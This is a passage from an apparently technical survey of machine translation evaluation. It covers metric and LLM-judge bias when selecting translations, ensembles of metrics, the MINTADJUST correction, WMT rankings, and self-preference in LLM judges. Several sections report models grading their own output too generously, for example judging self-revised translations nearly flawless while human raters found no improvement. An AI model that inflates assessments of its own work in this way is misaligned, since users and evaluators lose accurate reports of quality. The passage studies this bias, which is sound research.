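The referee, Llama 3.3 70B, may share some of the judges' preferences. Even if its verdicts are right, the results on chat answers are weak evidence about translation. Prometheus 2 8x7B was much better than the 7B version at ranking translations of book passages but hardly any better at selecting chat answers. Adding translation examples to the training data of a Qwen-based judge greatly improved its agreement with people on book passages but lowered its win rate on chat answers from 61.4% to 59.7%.

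The older experiment by Wu and colleagues suggests that part of Prometheus's success at chat does not depend on its judgement. MBR decoding raised the average win rate by 3.6 points with Prometheus, 1.5 with BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in context, and 1.3 with ROUGE, which only counts shared words. Choosing an answer that resembled the others was therefore enough to achieve more than a third of Prometheus's gain. On MT-Bench, which scores answers from 1 to 10, the gains were 0.28 with Prometheus and 0.11 with ROUGE.

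Both chat experiments also used a low sampling temperature, which makes improbable tokens rarer. Their candidates were probably almost as good as greedy output, so the judges had only a small difference in quality to make up. The translation experiment used a different sampling method, and its candidates may have been further below greedy output in quality.

### Old judges and current ones

Concluding from lower scores that Prometheus 2 7B and InstructScore selected worse translations requires assuming that the metrics remain reliable on translations a judge has selected. This is the argument's weakest premise, but mainly for chrF, which penalises paraphrase. The drop in COMET is better evidence that the translations were worse. Prometheus has a poor record on book passages, so it is unlikely to have recognised quality that COMET missed. Its selections were probably somewhat worse than greedy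 output, although sampling may explain part of the difference.

InstructScore is a harder case because it is nearly as accurate as COMET-22 on ordinary Chinese-to-English translations, so there would be little reason to prefer either metric if they disagreed about one of those. But when InstructScore is used to select translations, a rise in its own score is weak evidence that they are better. COMET's fall of 0.58 points is more independent evidence, and it makes a small loss of quality more likely than a gain.

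For current judges, the weakest assumption is that the metrics track human preference among good translations. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 ranked such translations much better than CometKiwi or MetricX did. If one of these judges selected translations that scored lower on those metrics, the judge would more likely be right than the metrics. A lower COMET-22 score would be stronger evidence of worse translations because COMET-22 uses a reference, but still weak on its own. It is also uncertain whether selection by these judges lowers scores at all.

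Some developers have stopped relying on neural metrics. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a Cohere translation model, states that xCOMET and MetricX no longer correlate well with human evaluation and uses GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge instead. It cites WMT's 2025 findings on evaluation, but those support only part of the claim, because GPT-4.1 led that year only in evaluating whole systems.

The human ratings from WMT's 2026 competition show that a system built around an LLM judge can do well. Kanojia and colleagues list the Amsterdam system among the six strongest participants. By their figures, it scored level with or slightly above GPT-5.5 and 1.5 to 2.9 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro.

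The ratings do not show how much the judge contributed. The Amsterdam system had Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 each write a translation and then revise it seven times. Gemini 3.5 Flash picked the best version from each model and then chose between the two. The annotators saw only the final choice, so its quality may come from the models, the revisions or the selection. Gemini may also have favoured its own translation over GPT's.

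Current judges can also make one-sided mistakes. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an LLM judge that scored the competition's translations without references. The judge gave human translations made by correcting machine output an average rank of 1.3, the best of any entry, while human translations written from scratch averaged 13.3.

The FACET team suggested that the judge might either give higher scores for polish or give lower scores for the freer choices of a translator who starts from the source. In Kanojia and colleagues' analysis, annotators rated the translations from scratch highest, which makes a mistake by the judge more likely. If a judge like this were used to select translations, it could favour those that follow the source's structure too closely. A fall in COMET or chrF against a freely worded human reference might then reflect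 a real loss of quality, even with a current judge.

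## Reducing and correcting the effect of selection on scores

Developers can select translations using several metrics together, so that a translation overrated by one metric is less likely to be chosen. Human ratings support this approach, at least in some languages. Developers can also leave the selection unchanged and correct the inflated score afterwards, but the correction that Pombal and colleagues propose has so far changed rankings very little.

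### Selecting with several metrics

In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag tested many combinations of 17 metrics. They had Gemini 1.0 Pro, an early Google model, produce 128 translations of each text in 14 language pairs. They then ranked the 128 candidates from 0 (best) to 127 (worst) under each metric, using the MBR score for metrics that need a reference and the direct score for quality-estimation metrics. Ranks put all the metrics on one scale, but they don't show how far apart the candidates' scores were.

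The simplest way to combine the ranks is to keep the candidate with the lowest average:

$$h^{*} = \underset{h \in H}{\arg\min}\; \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M} \text{rank}_m(h)$$

H is the candidate pool and M is the set of metrics. Kovacs and colleagues also tried the median rank, the 75th percentile and the worst rank. An invented example with five metrics shows how the choices can differ:

| Candidate | Ranks | Average | Median | 75th percentile | Worst |
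|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 1, 40, 90 | 26.2 | 1 | 40 | 90 |
| B | 12, 13, 14, 15, 16 | 14 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
| C | 2, 3, 5, 10, 30 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 30 |

Selecting by median rank gives A, even though two metrics place it far down the list. Selecting by worst rank gives B, which no metric ranks first. The average and the 75th percentile both give C. The only ensembles that went on to human evaluation were those that use the average and some that work in two steps.

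The two-step ensembles first use quality estimation to keep the best candidates, for example 32 of the 128, and then run MBR decoding on those. Running MBR decoding with four metrics on all 128 candidates takes about 65,500 scores, whereas filtering to 32 first takes 128 scores and the MBR step about 4,100.

The normal model from the discussion of the winner's error shows when an ensemble should help. Suppose K metrics each have a correlation of ρ with true quality and a correlation of r with one another. The average of their standardised scores then has a correlation with quality of

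$$\rho_K = \frac{\rho\sqrt{K}}{\sqrt{1 + (K-1)\,r}}$$

If five metrics each have ρ = 0.3 and their errors are unrelated, r is 0.09 and the ensemble's ρ is 0.58, nearly twice that of one metric. If the metrics share many errors and r is 0.6, the ensemble's ρ is only 0.36. An ensemble therefore helps mainly when its metrics make different errors.

### Human ratings of the selected translations

Kovacs and colleagues had human raters annotate 400 source texts in each of six language pairs with MQM. The same rater marked every version of a given text, so differences in strictness between raters could not favour one method. The table gives average error points, so lower is better. The overall figures also cover translation from English into Swahili, Hausa, Hindi and Malayalam. For some metrics, the raters saw selections only in the two pairs shown separately.

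| Translation | All six pairs | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.52 | 2.22 | 2.56 |
| Human reference | 1.80 | 2.52 | 2.42 |
| Selected by MetricX | 1.59 | 2.38 | 3.15 |
| Selected by MetricX, without reference | 1.77 | 2.32 | 3.05 |
| Selected by xCOMET-XXL | – | 2.74 | 3.04 |
| Selected by CometKiwi-XXL | – | 2.96 | 2.98 |
| Selected by COMET-22 | – | 2.07 | 2.65 |
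| Both versions of MetricX, in two steps | 1.53 | 2.13 | 2.81 |
| Lexical and other metrics, average rank | 1.27 | 1.89 | 2.49 |
| The same without lexical metrics | 1.28 | 1.83 | 2.53 |
| The same without lexical metrics, in two steps | 1.27 | 1.69 | 2.55 |

No single metric clearly improved on greedy decoding, and several made the translations worse. The three broad ensembles reduced error points by about a sixth, a statistically significant improvement.

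Automatic scores differed sharply from human ratings for translations selected with a single metric. When MetricX selected the translations, its own error score fell from 1.58 to 0.66 on average over the 14 language pairs, and the largest xCOMET model's score rose from 82.3 to 85.5. However, the raters found slightly more errors than in greedy output. Selecting with the reference-free version of MetricX improved the scores from all the xCOMET and CometKiwi models in the study, but the raters' error points rose by 16%.

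COMET-22 was a better guide in these cases. Its score fell slightly when MetricX selected the translations and by 0.8 points when the reference-free version of MetricX did, the same drop as after selection by Prometheus. The comparison is loose because the COMET averages cover more languages than the human ratings, and the selectors and translation models differ. Still, it supports the view that Prometheus probably picked somewhat worse translations.

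The composition of the ensemble mattered more than its size. Two versions of MetricX together did no better than greedy decoding, while adding COMET-22, BLEURT and YiSi, a metric that compares meanings, produced nearly all of the gain. Lexical metrics added almost nothing. The two-step ensemble matched the others with a fraction of the computation, so most of the benefit doesn't require an exhaustive comparison of the candidates.

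In a check by Kovacs and colleagues, combining closely related metrics also did little to improve agreement with human ratings. For Chinese to English, the MBR scores of one xCOMET model had a Kendall's tau of 0.336 with the human ratings. Averaging these scores with the MBR scores of another xCOMET model and COMET-22 raised tau only to 0.348.

The ensembles' gains also varied by language pair. From English to Malayalam, the ensemble with lexical metrics cut error points from 1.74 to 1.31, and from English to Swahili from 1.03 to 0.75. From Chinese to English, the direction in which Prometheus and InstructScore made their selections, the ensemble cut them only from 2.56 to 2.49, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

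Single metrics may have failed because they favored fluency over accuracy. When MetricX selected Chinese-to-English translations, fluency errors fell from 0.42 to 0.28 points, but accuracy errors rose from 1.72 to 2.57. In one text, a customer asks whether a parcel has been sent, and the seller answers "not yet" and promises to ship it that afternoon. MetricX and xCOMET each selected a translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. The rater gave it 11 error points, but MetricX scored it better than the correct greedy version. COMET-22 and CometKiwi scored it worse than the greedy version, and the ensembles did not select it.

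These results conflict with the earlier experiment by Freitag and colleagues, in which selection by BLEURT clearly reduced errors. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that greedy output from older models was less fluent, so selection had more to improve. Modern LLMs already write fluently, but some metrics still tend to give high scores to fluent mistakes. MBR decoding with MetricX also ignores the source text, so it can select a mistake that occurs in many candidates. Kovacs and colleagues checked whether unfamiliar kinds of text explained the results and found no clear pattern.

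The 2024 study used one translation model and one rater per translation. Its ensembles included no LLM judge. The Amsterdam system in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* combined two translation models but used a single judge for every choice, so any consistent preference the judge had for a certain style would not cancel out.

Adding a second judge would also be expensive. A full tournament among the system's 16 candidates would take 240 calls to one judge. The Amsterdam team reduced this to 142 by running a tournament for each translation model and then comparing only each model's winner with the other model's candidates. The team did not test combining Gemini's and GPT-5.4's votes, so its results don't show whether two judges, or a judge and several metrics, would select better translations than one good judge.

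### Averaging metrics to rank systems

Combining scores can also make an evaluation harder to distort. WMT has done this with AutoRank, an automatic ranking that it computes before the human results are available. The 2024 version, described in *Preliminary WMT24 Ranking of General MT Systems and LLMs* (2024), used MetricX and CometKiwi. It rescaled each metric's system averages to run from 1 to the number of systems and averaged the two.

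For 2025 the organisers used five scores, including two from LLM judges, and changed the scaling. If one system scores 10 and the rest between 80 and 90, the older method squeezes the rest into an eighth of the scale. That metric then has little influence on their order. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* gives the replacement:

$$z_s = \frac{x_s - \text{median}(x)}{\max(\varepsilon,\; Q_{100} - Q_{25})}$$

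Here x_s is a system's average on one metric, Q₁₀₀ is the highest score of any system, Q₂₅ is the 25th percentile, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. In the example, one very poor system no longer determines the unit. AutoRank averages the z values across metrics and rescales the result so that the best system gets 1.

Better scaling cannot remove an error that several metrics share. The 2025 results for English to Egyptian Arabic show an extreme case of this. The human ratings come from Kocmi and colleagues, and the automatic figures come from the preliminary ranking.

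| System | Human rating | AutoRank (1 is best) | xCOMET | GPT-4.1 as judge | Command A as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 77.0 | 6.5 | 0.265 | 84.1 | 78.4 |
| Command A | 74.0 | 8.3 | 0.238 | 80.0 | 75.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.6 | 5.6 | 0.267 | 84.5 | 79.5 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.388 | 75.0 | 76.3 |
| Wenyiil | 1.4 | 2.5 | 0.337 | 73.3 | 79.2 |

The annotators rated AutoRank's top system as nearly worthless. Kocmi and colleagues report that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect. Quality-estimation metrics would probably miss this error because they usually aren't told the target language, but the prompt for the LLM judges named it. The five systems that GPT-4.1 scored highest were also the annotators' top five machine systems, although one of them was GPT-4.1 itself. Command A separated the good systems from the bad ones much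 less clearly.

An LLM judge in an ensemble can therefore detect a problem that the other metrics miss and still have too little weight to change the result. Here the cause was mainly the dialect. Selecting translations or training a system with a metric can have the same effect, because it raises several related scores at once. Shy-hunyuan-MT was trained with both xCOMET and an LLM judge, which Kocmi and colleagues suggest as a reason it ranked high on automatic metrics in other languages.

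### Tower-v2 at WMT24

Pombal and colleagues used the 2024 competition to test ways to correct for selection. Tower-v2, from the translation company Unbabel, used COMET to select its translations and came first in the automatic rankings, but not in the human ones. A good correction should move it closer to its human rank.

The researchers measured this with soft pairwise accuracy:

$$\text{SPA} = \binom{N}{2}^{-1}\sum_{i<j}\left(1 - \left|p^{h}_{ij} - p^{m}_{ij}\right|\right)$$

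N is the number of systems. For each pair i and j, p^h comes from a statistical test of whether people prefer i, and p^m from the same test on the metric's scores. A value near 0 means strong evidence that i is better, a value near 1 means strong evidence for j, and 0.5 means no evidence either way. Three invented pairs show how the measure works:

| Human p | Metric p | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
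| 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.90 |

In the last pair, the metric reverses the human order but loses little credit, because both results were very uncertain. The average is 0.62, whereas simply counting the correctly ordered pairs would give one in three. Pombal and colleagues counted only pairs that included Tower-v2. They also reported a separate figure for its comparisons with three strong rivals, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

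### How MINTADJUST works

MINTADJUST, the correction that Pombal and colleagues propose, estimates the COMET score a translation would normally get, given its scores on other metrics. It needs no human ratings. In the main experiment it had three steps:

1. Collect translations that COMET did not influence, in this case Tower-v2's greedy output. Score each one with COMET and with chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX.
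2. Train a random forest to predict the COMET score from the other four. A random forest is a large set of decision trees, each fitted to a random sample of the data, whose predictions it averages. This one had 1,000 trees with a maximum depth of 4, so each tree asks at most four yes-or-no questions, such as whether chrF is above 50.
3. Score the translations of every system in the comparison with the other four metrics, and replace each COMET score with the forest's prediction.

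Suppose a selected translation scores 90 on COMET, but ordinary translations with similar scores on the other four metrics average 86 on COMET. The translation's adjusted score is then about 86, and the system's adjusted score is the average of these adjusted scores over a test set.

The final score does not use COMET's score for the translation. It is in effect a combination of the other metrics, weighted to approximate COMET's scores on ordinary output. If selection produced a real improvement that only COMET detects, the adjustment removes that too. Selection by COMET also inflates related metrics, so the other metrics are not fully independent. Pombal and colleagues expected this inflation to be smaller than COMET's own and hoped that a varied set of metrics would dilute it.

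### How much the adjustment helped

The gain was negligible over all systems and small among the strong ones. These are averages over the 11 language pairs:

| Tower-v2 ranked by | All rivals | Strong rivals |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 |
| xCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| CometKiwi | 0.8219 | 0.6476 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| AutoRank | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| COMET, unadjusted | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
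| MINTADJUST | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

The version of AutoRank in this table combines chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX, so MINTADJUST's advantage is over a reconstruction and not over WMT's official ranking. For single translations, MINTADJUST put 49.56% of pairs in the human order, compared with 49.55% for COMET. Among strong systems the figures were 45.51% and 44.58%. (They are below 50% partly because a tie in the human scores counts as an error unless the metric also gives a tie.)

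Some individual languages changed more than the average over all rivals. The adjustment raised soft pairwise accuracy from 0.548 to 0.602 for English to Japanese but lowered it from 0.814 to 0.715 for English to Ukrainian. Without Ukrainian, the average gain would have been about 0.01.

Replacing COMET with one different metric did no better because the neural metrics gave almost the same verdict on Tower-v2. In eight of the 11 language pairs, COMET, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX had identical accuracies against strong rivals to four decimal places. The likely reason is that each placed Tower-v2 ahead of all three with near certainty. Their accuracy then depended only on whether the annotators agreed, as these examples show:

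| Direction, strong rivals only | COMET | xCOMET | chrF | MINTADJUST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Czech | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| English to Russian | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.98 |
| English to Icelandic | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| English to Japanese | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Japanese to Chinese | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.27 |

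For Czech and Russian, the annotators apparently also preferred Tower-v2, so its high scores needed no correction. For Japanese to Chinese, the annotators mostly preferred its rivals, and MINTADJUST barely moved the result towards the annotators' judgments. chrF was the most accurate in the last four rows but badly wrong in the first two. It tended to rank Tower-v2 below its rivals, probably because selection by COMET reduces overlap with the reference. This ranking was right only where the annotators also preferred the rivals. Neither kind of metric showed in which languages selection had worked.

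The choice of input metrics made more difference than the adjustment itself. Pombal and colleagues tried six sets of metrics and three sources of training translations. For Tower-v2 against all rivals, the results were:

| Input metrics | Trained on Tower-v2's greedy output | Trained on Claude's output | Trained on all other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four in the main experiment | 0.8278 | 0.8263 | 0.8347 |
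| All available except COMET | 0.8356 | 0.8338 | 0.8356 |
| Quality estimation only | 0.8199 | 0.8199 | 0.8199 |
| Reference-based only | 0.8512 | 0.8615 | 0.8656 |
| Neural only | 0.8225 | 0.8205 | 0.8236 |
| Lexical only | 0.6074 | 0.6014 | 0.6505 |

The method does not need greedy output from the affected system, which is useful because competition organisers rarely have it. Reference-based metrics worked best, perhaps because they include both neural and lexical metrics, which selection affects in opposite ways. Using only quality-estimation metrics gave exactly the same accuracy as unadjusted xCOMET, so they seem to have corrected nothing.

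The best figure, 0.8656, probably overstates what the method would achieve on new data, because it is the highest of 18 results on the same test and so is itself subject to the winner's error. Some of the improvement comes from the choice of metrics. A variant of AutoRank that scales and averages scores translation by translation, without any training, reached 0.8457 with the same reference-based metrics.

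### Applying the correction to an LLM judge

Pombal and colleagues tested MINTADJUST on COMET but not on Prometheus or InstructScore. In principle the procedure would be the same. For Prometheus, a researcher would collect its grades for unselected translations, train a forest to predict them from chrF, COMET and other metrics, and apply the forest to the translations Prometheus had selected.

The result is partly predictable, because Prometheus's selections scored lower than greedy output on chrF and COMET. If Prometheus usually gives higher grades to translations that score well on those metrics, the adjusted grade for its selections would probably fall below the one for greedy output. If its grades are only weakly related to the metrics, the forest would predict a grade close to the average for every translation, and the adjusted grades would be a poor measure of quality.

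The correction could do harm with a stronger judge, such as Gemini 3.5 Flash. Replacing the judge's verdicts with a prediction from weaker metrics would remove the inflation, but it would also lose differences in quality that the judge detects and the metrics miss. This kind of correction is more suitable for a judge that is no better than the metrics used to adjust it.

As a more direct solution, Kovacs and colleagues suggest having people annotate selected translations and training a metric on those ratings. They expect this to be slow and expensive, and the trained metric might not work for output from another translation model or selector. WMT (2026) dropped its preliminary automatic ranking and planned to have people rate every submitted system except obviously broken ones.

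## Judges that score their own model's translations

Metric interference inflates the grades that Prometheus gives to translations it selected, even though Tower wrote them. GPT-4.1 may also grade its own translations too highly, even when there is only one candidate and so no selection. The cause may be self-preference, where a judge favours the way its own model writes.

Self-preference is a consistent error in favour of one author, whereas random errors are enough to cause interference. A system can be exposed to either effect, both or neither:

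| | Judge did not select the translation | Judge selected the translation |
|---|---|---|
| Another model wrote it | Neither: GPT-4.1 grades Tower's greedy output | Interference: Prometheus grades its picks from Tower's output |
| The judge's own model wrote it | Self-preference: GPT-4.1 grades its own greedy output | Both: a model grades the sample it liked best among its own |

Self-preference and interference also have different remedies. A judge from another company avoids self-preference, but if that judge also selects the translations, its scores for them will be inflated. Scoring unselected translations with the original judge avoids interference but not self-preference.

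The two effects are easy to confuse with each other and with general leniency. In *MITRA-Swarm*, a Gemma 4 model writes translations of Sanskrit verse and also acts as the judge that steers the translation. It scored all 12 versions of the system 1.9 to 6.8 points higher, out of 100, than GPT-4o-mini did. The paper attributes the whole gap to self-preference. Selection cannot explain the gap for one version, which translates in a single pass, but Gemma may be more lenient than GPT-4o-mini towards all translations. To rule that out, both judges would have to score translations from an unrelated model.

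### Models that rank themselves first

Ranks are less sensitive to leniency than scores, because a judge that adds five points to everything leaves the order unchanged. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, defined a model's bias as the rank it gives itself minus the average rank its peers give it:

$$\text{bias}_i = \theta_{i,i} - \frac{1}{|M|-1}\sum_{o \neq i}\theta_{i,o}$$

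M is the set of models, and θ with subscripts i and o is the average rank that model o gives model i's translations, where 1 is best. A negative bias means the model ranks its own translations higher than the other models rank them.

The researchers wanted to know whether a single model can supply a whole benchmark by writing the test texts and then grading the translations. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. The main tests ran from four languages with little training data (Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo) into English, with two more from English into Bemba and Aymara. For each direction, each model wrote 200 texts, all three models translated them, and the author of the texts graded the translations from 1 to 6 without a reference. These are the average ranks for translation into English:

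| Translations by | Gemini's benchmark | GPT-4.1's benchmark | Claude's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 |

Each model came first on its own benchmark. Claude gave itself an average rank of 1.123, while Gemini and GPT-4.1 gave it 1.564 and 1.782. Claude's bias is the average rank it gave itself minus the mean of the other two, or 1.123 − (1.564 + 1.782)/2 = −0.550.

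To separate the two roles, the researchers also had MetricX grade translations of the model-written texts, and had the models grade translations of human-written texts from FLORES-200, a standard multilingual test set. The average biases for translation into English were:

| The model's role | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Judges the translations | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
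| Does both | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

Only the judging row isolates self-preference. When MetricX did the grading, a model's advantage came from sitting a test it had written itself.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the bias from writing the texts and the bias from judging them compound. For all three models, the bias was significantly larger when the model did both than when it only wrote the texts. However, Gemini and GPT-4.1 were more biased when they only judged, using human-written texts, than when they did both. The researchers report the judge-only figures in an appendix and warn against comparing them directly with the others because the texts differ. Even so, the figures give little reason to think that model-written texts made these two judges more biased. Only Claude's results are fully consistent with compounding.

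The measure can overstate self-preference because the peers are biased too. Suppose three equally good models each rank themselves first and order the other two at random. Each model gets a rank of 1 from itself and an average rank of 2.5 from its peers, so its measured bias is −1.5. A neutral judge would give each model an average rank of 2, so a third of the measured bias comes from the peers ranking themselves first.

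Ties could also distort the results. Many translations tied and shared the better rank, which is why the average ranks are so close to 1, so a judge that gave every translation the same grade would seem to favour itself. This doesn't explain Claude's result, because Claude ranked only its own translations unusually high. It gave Gemini an average rank of 1.457, close to the 1.509 Gemini received from GPT-4.1, and it gave GPT-4.1 an average of 1.506, close to the 1.525 GPT-4.1 received from Gemini. The study had no ground truth, such as human ratings, to show how much of Claude's high ranking of its own translations was deserved.

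### Where the bias comes from

Part of the explanation is that a model falls back on a few habits when it writes in a language it knows poorly. Xu and colleagues found that one model's Bemba or Aymara texts on different topics resembled each other more than they resembled the other models' texts. Some texts broke down into loops, and 22.3% of Gemini's and 5.8% of GPT-4.1's contained at least ten repeated four-word sequences. In an Aymara text about mobile phones, Gemini wrote the word "lurawinak" dozens of times in a row. When Gemini translated this text into English, it dropped the repetition and ended smoothly with "carrying out various other activities".

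Gemini removed the repetition from 19% of its own faulty Bemba texts when translating them, while GPT-4.1 removed it from 14% of the same texts and Claude from 5%. But such repetition cannot be the main cause of the bias, because Claude's texts contained none and Claude had the largest bias in the double role.

The models also avoided writing text they could not translate. The average MetricX error score was 8.49 when Gemini wrote only a Bemba source text, and 2.73 when it wrote the text together with a reference translation. The bias remained even when the models wrote only the source text. For translation from Bemba, it was still −0.515 for Gemini, −0.253 for GPT-4.1 and −0.763 for Claude.

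More varied texts helped, but mostly when the model was not the judge. From each model's 200 texts, the researchers took the 50 that were most like its other texts and the 50 that were least like them. These are the average biases from Aymara and Bemba into English:

| Graded by | Texts | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX | most alike | −0.240 | −0.296 | −0.205 |
| MetricX | most varied | −0.170 | −0.195 | 0.045 |
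| The model itself | most alike | −0.400 | −0.280 | −0.685 |
| The model itself | most varied | −0.250 | −0.265 | −0.600 |

With varied texts, Claude no longer had an advantage under MetricX, but it kept most of its bias when it graded the translations itself. When GPT-4.1 was its own judge, the change was not statistically significant.

The bias nearly disappeared in translation from English into Bemba and Aymara, where it ranged from −0.15 to 0.14. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the models' better command of English, which makes the source texts they write more varied and less distinctive. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the judges' bias was also close to zero in this direction when people had written the source texts. Another possible explanation, which the study did not test, is that a model that misreads a Bemba sentence when translating it into English misreads it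 the same way when judging, and so fails to detect the error in its own translation.

Self-preference may matter much less in major languages. From Chinese to English, each model again gave its own translations the highest average grade, but by at most 0.1 points on the 1-to-6 scale. Nearly every translation scored close to the judge's usual maximum, which left little room for any bias to show.

Other translation studies have found little or no self-preference:

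- In *M-GATE* (2026), small GPT, Claude and Gemini models compared English sentences with versions translated into another language and back. The study found a slight self-preference, concentrated in the Gemini judge.
- *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on its own translations. Its scores were 0.3 points above those of the judge Grok 4.3, which could easily be chance, and 2.4 points below those of DeepSeek V4 Pro. It was 10 to 22 points stricter than both on weak translations, including those of a smaller Gemini model.
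- *DiscoX* (2025) reports no self-preference for Gemini 2.5 Pro on expert texts, on thinner evidence. People gave Gemini's translations 61.35 points, Gemini gave them 69.66, and two other judges gave them 64.70 and 74.96. All three judges were more generous than people, and Gemini was in the middle.

Self-preference in LLM judges therefore varies with the model, the language and the difficulty of the text, so a result for Bemba is weak evidence about Chinese or German.

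### Revising a translation by one's own verdict

Both effects can occur when a model repeatedly revises its own translation and judges whether each revision is an improvement. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studied this with six models of the time, including GPT-4 and an early Gemini. Each model translated a text into English, listed the translation's errors in the style of MQM, and wrote a revision. It kept the revision only if it scored it higher than the previous version. The process ran for ten rounds.

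One annotator rated 50 translations from Yoruba before and after the ten rounds, on a scale from −25 to 0:

| Model | Human rating before | Human rating after | Own score before | Own score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −15.0 | −15.1 | −6.92 | −0.52 |
| GPT-3.5 | −22.2 | −21.9 | −2.61 | −0.03 |
| Gemini | −17.3 | −18.3 | −8.92 | −0.72 |

By their own scores, all three models ended with nearly flawless translations. The annotator found no real improvement.

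In one Yoruba text, a researcher describes four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4 first translated this as "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes", and both GPT-4 and the annotator scored the translation −11. After two revisions, it read "four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes", which GPT-4 scored a perfect 0 and the annotator still scored −11.

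A second experiment separates the two effects. Three open models generated up to 32 translations of each Yoruba text and picked the best by their own scores. Xu and colleagues compared those scores with BLEURT scores converted to the human scale. LLaMA 2 7B overrated its translation by 8.75 points with one sample, 14.1 with four and 20.9 with 32. Selection cannot have caused the first 8.75 points, because there was only one translation to choose from, but the other 12 or so appeared only with selection.

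The first part of the gap need not be self-preference, because a model that is lenient or weak in Yoruba would overrate anyone's translation. Xu and colleagues have some evidence that authorship also matters. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini to rewrite, in their own words, 100 translations from Madlad-400, a Google translation model. Before the rewriting, GPT-4 and Gemini scored the translations lower than BLEURT did. Afterwards, all three models' scores rose relative to BLEURT. The judges were the same both times, so general leniency cannot explain the change.

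Feedback from InstructScore worked better than the models' own feedback. Using its error lists, GPT-4 raised the score of its sentence about the mice from −11 to −1 in two revisions, and the BLEURT scores of all three models improved steadily. But InstructScore used the reference translation, which would not exist for a new text.

Later studies found better results for revision, though not for asking models to identify their own errors first. In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (Tan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), professional translators assessed more than a million words of literary translation by four newer models, including GPT-5.2. The overall rating rose by 1.3 to 3.7 points out of 100 when the prompt simply asked for a better translation, but by only 0.4 to 2.4 points when the model first had to list its errors. Under the simple prompt, style and fluency improved for all four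 models, but accuracy improved for only one and fell slightly for the other three.

Liu, Tomori and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback as an Interface*, found that models made their translations worse when they revised them using their own feedback. They tested seven open models, with up to 27 billion parameters, on parliamentary speeches, and the average xCOMET score fell from 83.46 to 81.40 after revision. With the best other model as critic, the average was 83.32, but the researchers picked that critic after seeing the results, so this figure may be too high. On a smaller set of texts, a second attempt without any feedback raised the score by 0.39 points.

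Bad advice seems a more likely cause of that loss than self-preference, since a judge that favors its own model's translation should suggest few changes and leave it much as it was. Neither of the later studies kept a revision only when the model's own score rose, so they don't show whether current models would inflate their scores as much as GPT-4 did in 2024.

### Judges trained on another model's text

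A judge may also favour text by a related model. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) studied medical answers and compared a judge's ranking with those of outside judges. It found that judges favoured answers by another model from their own family about as much as their own. Showing judges the name of the model that wrote each answer slightly reduced the effect, which suggests that it comes from the text and not the name.

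Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, asked whether judges also favour models that learned from them. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained copies of two smaller models on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the trained copies, or students, in pairs. The leakage score measures how far each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' rates. If GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50% and GPT-4o's excess is 20%. The final score averages the two judges' excesses:

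| Pair of judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The leakage was large only in pairs that included Gemini, so it is less general than the averages suggest. It was also smaller when the judges were only relatives of the models that had written the training data. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, it fell to 8.9% with close relatives as judges and to 2.8% with more distant ones.

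The judges could not reliably tell which answers came from their own students. A small classifier trained to identify the student was right 82.4% of the time, so the answers did carry recognisable traces. In a later test with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%.

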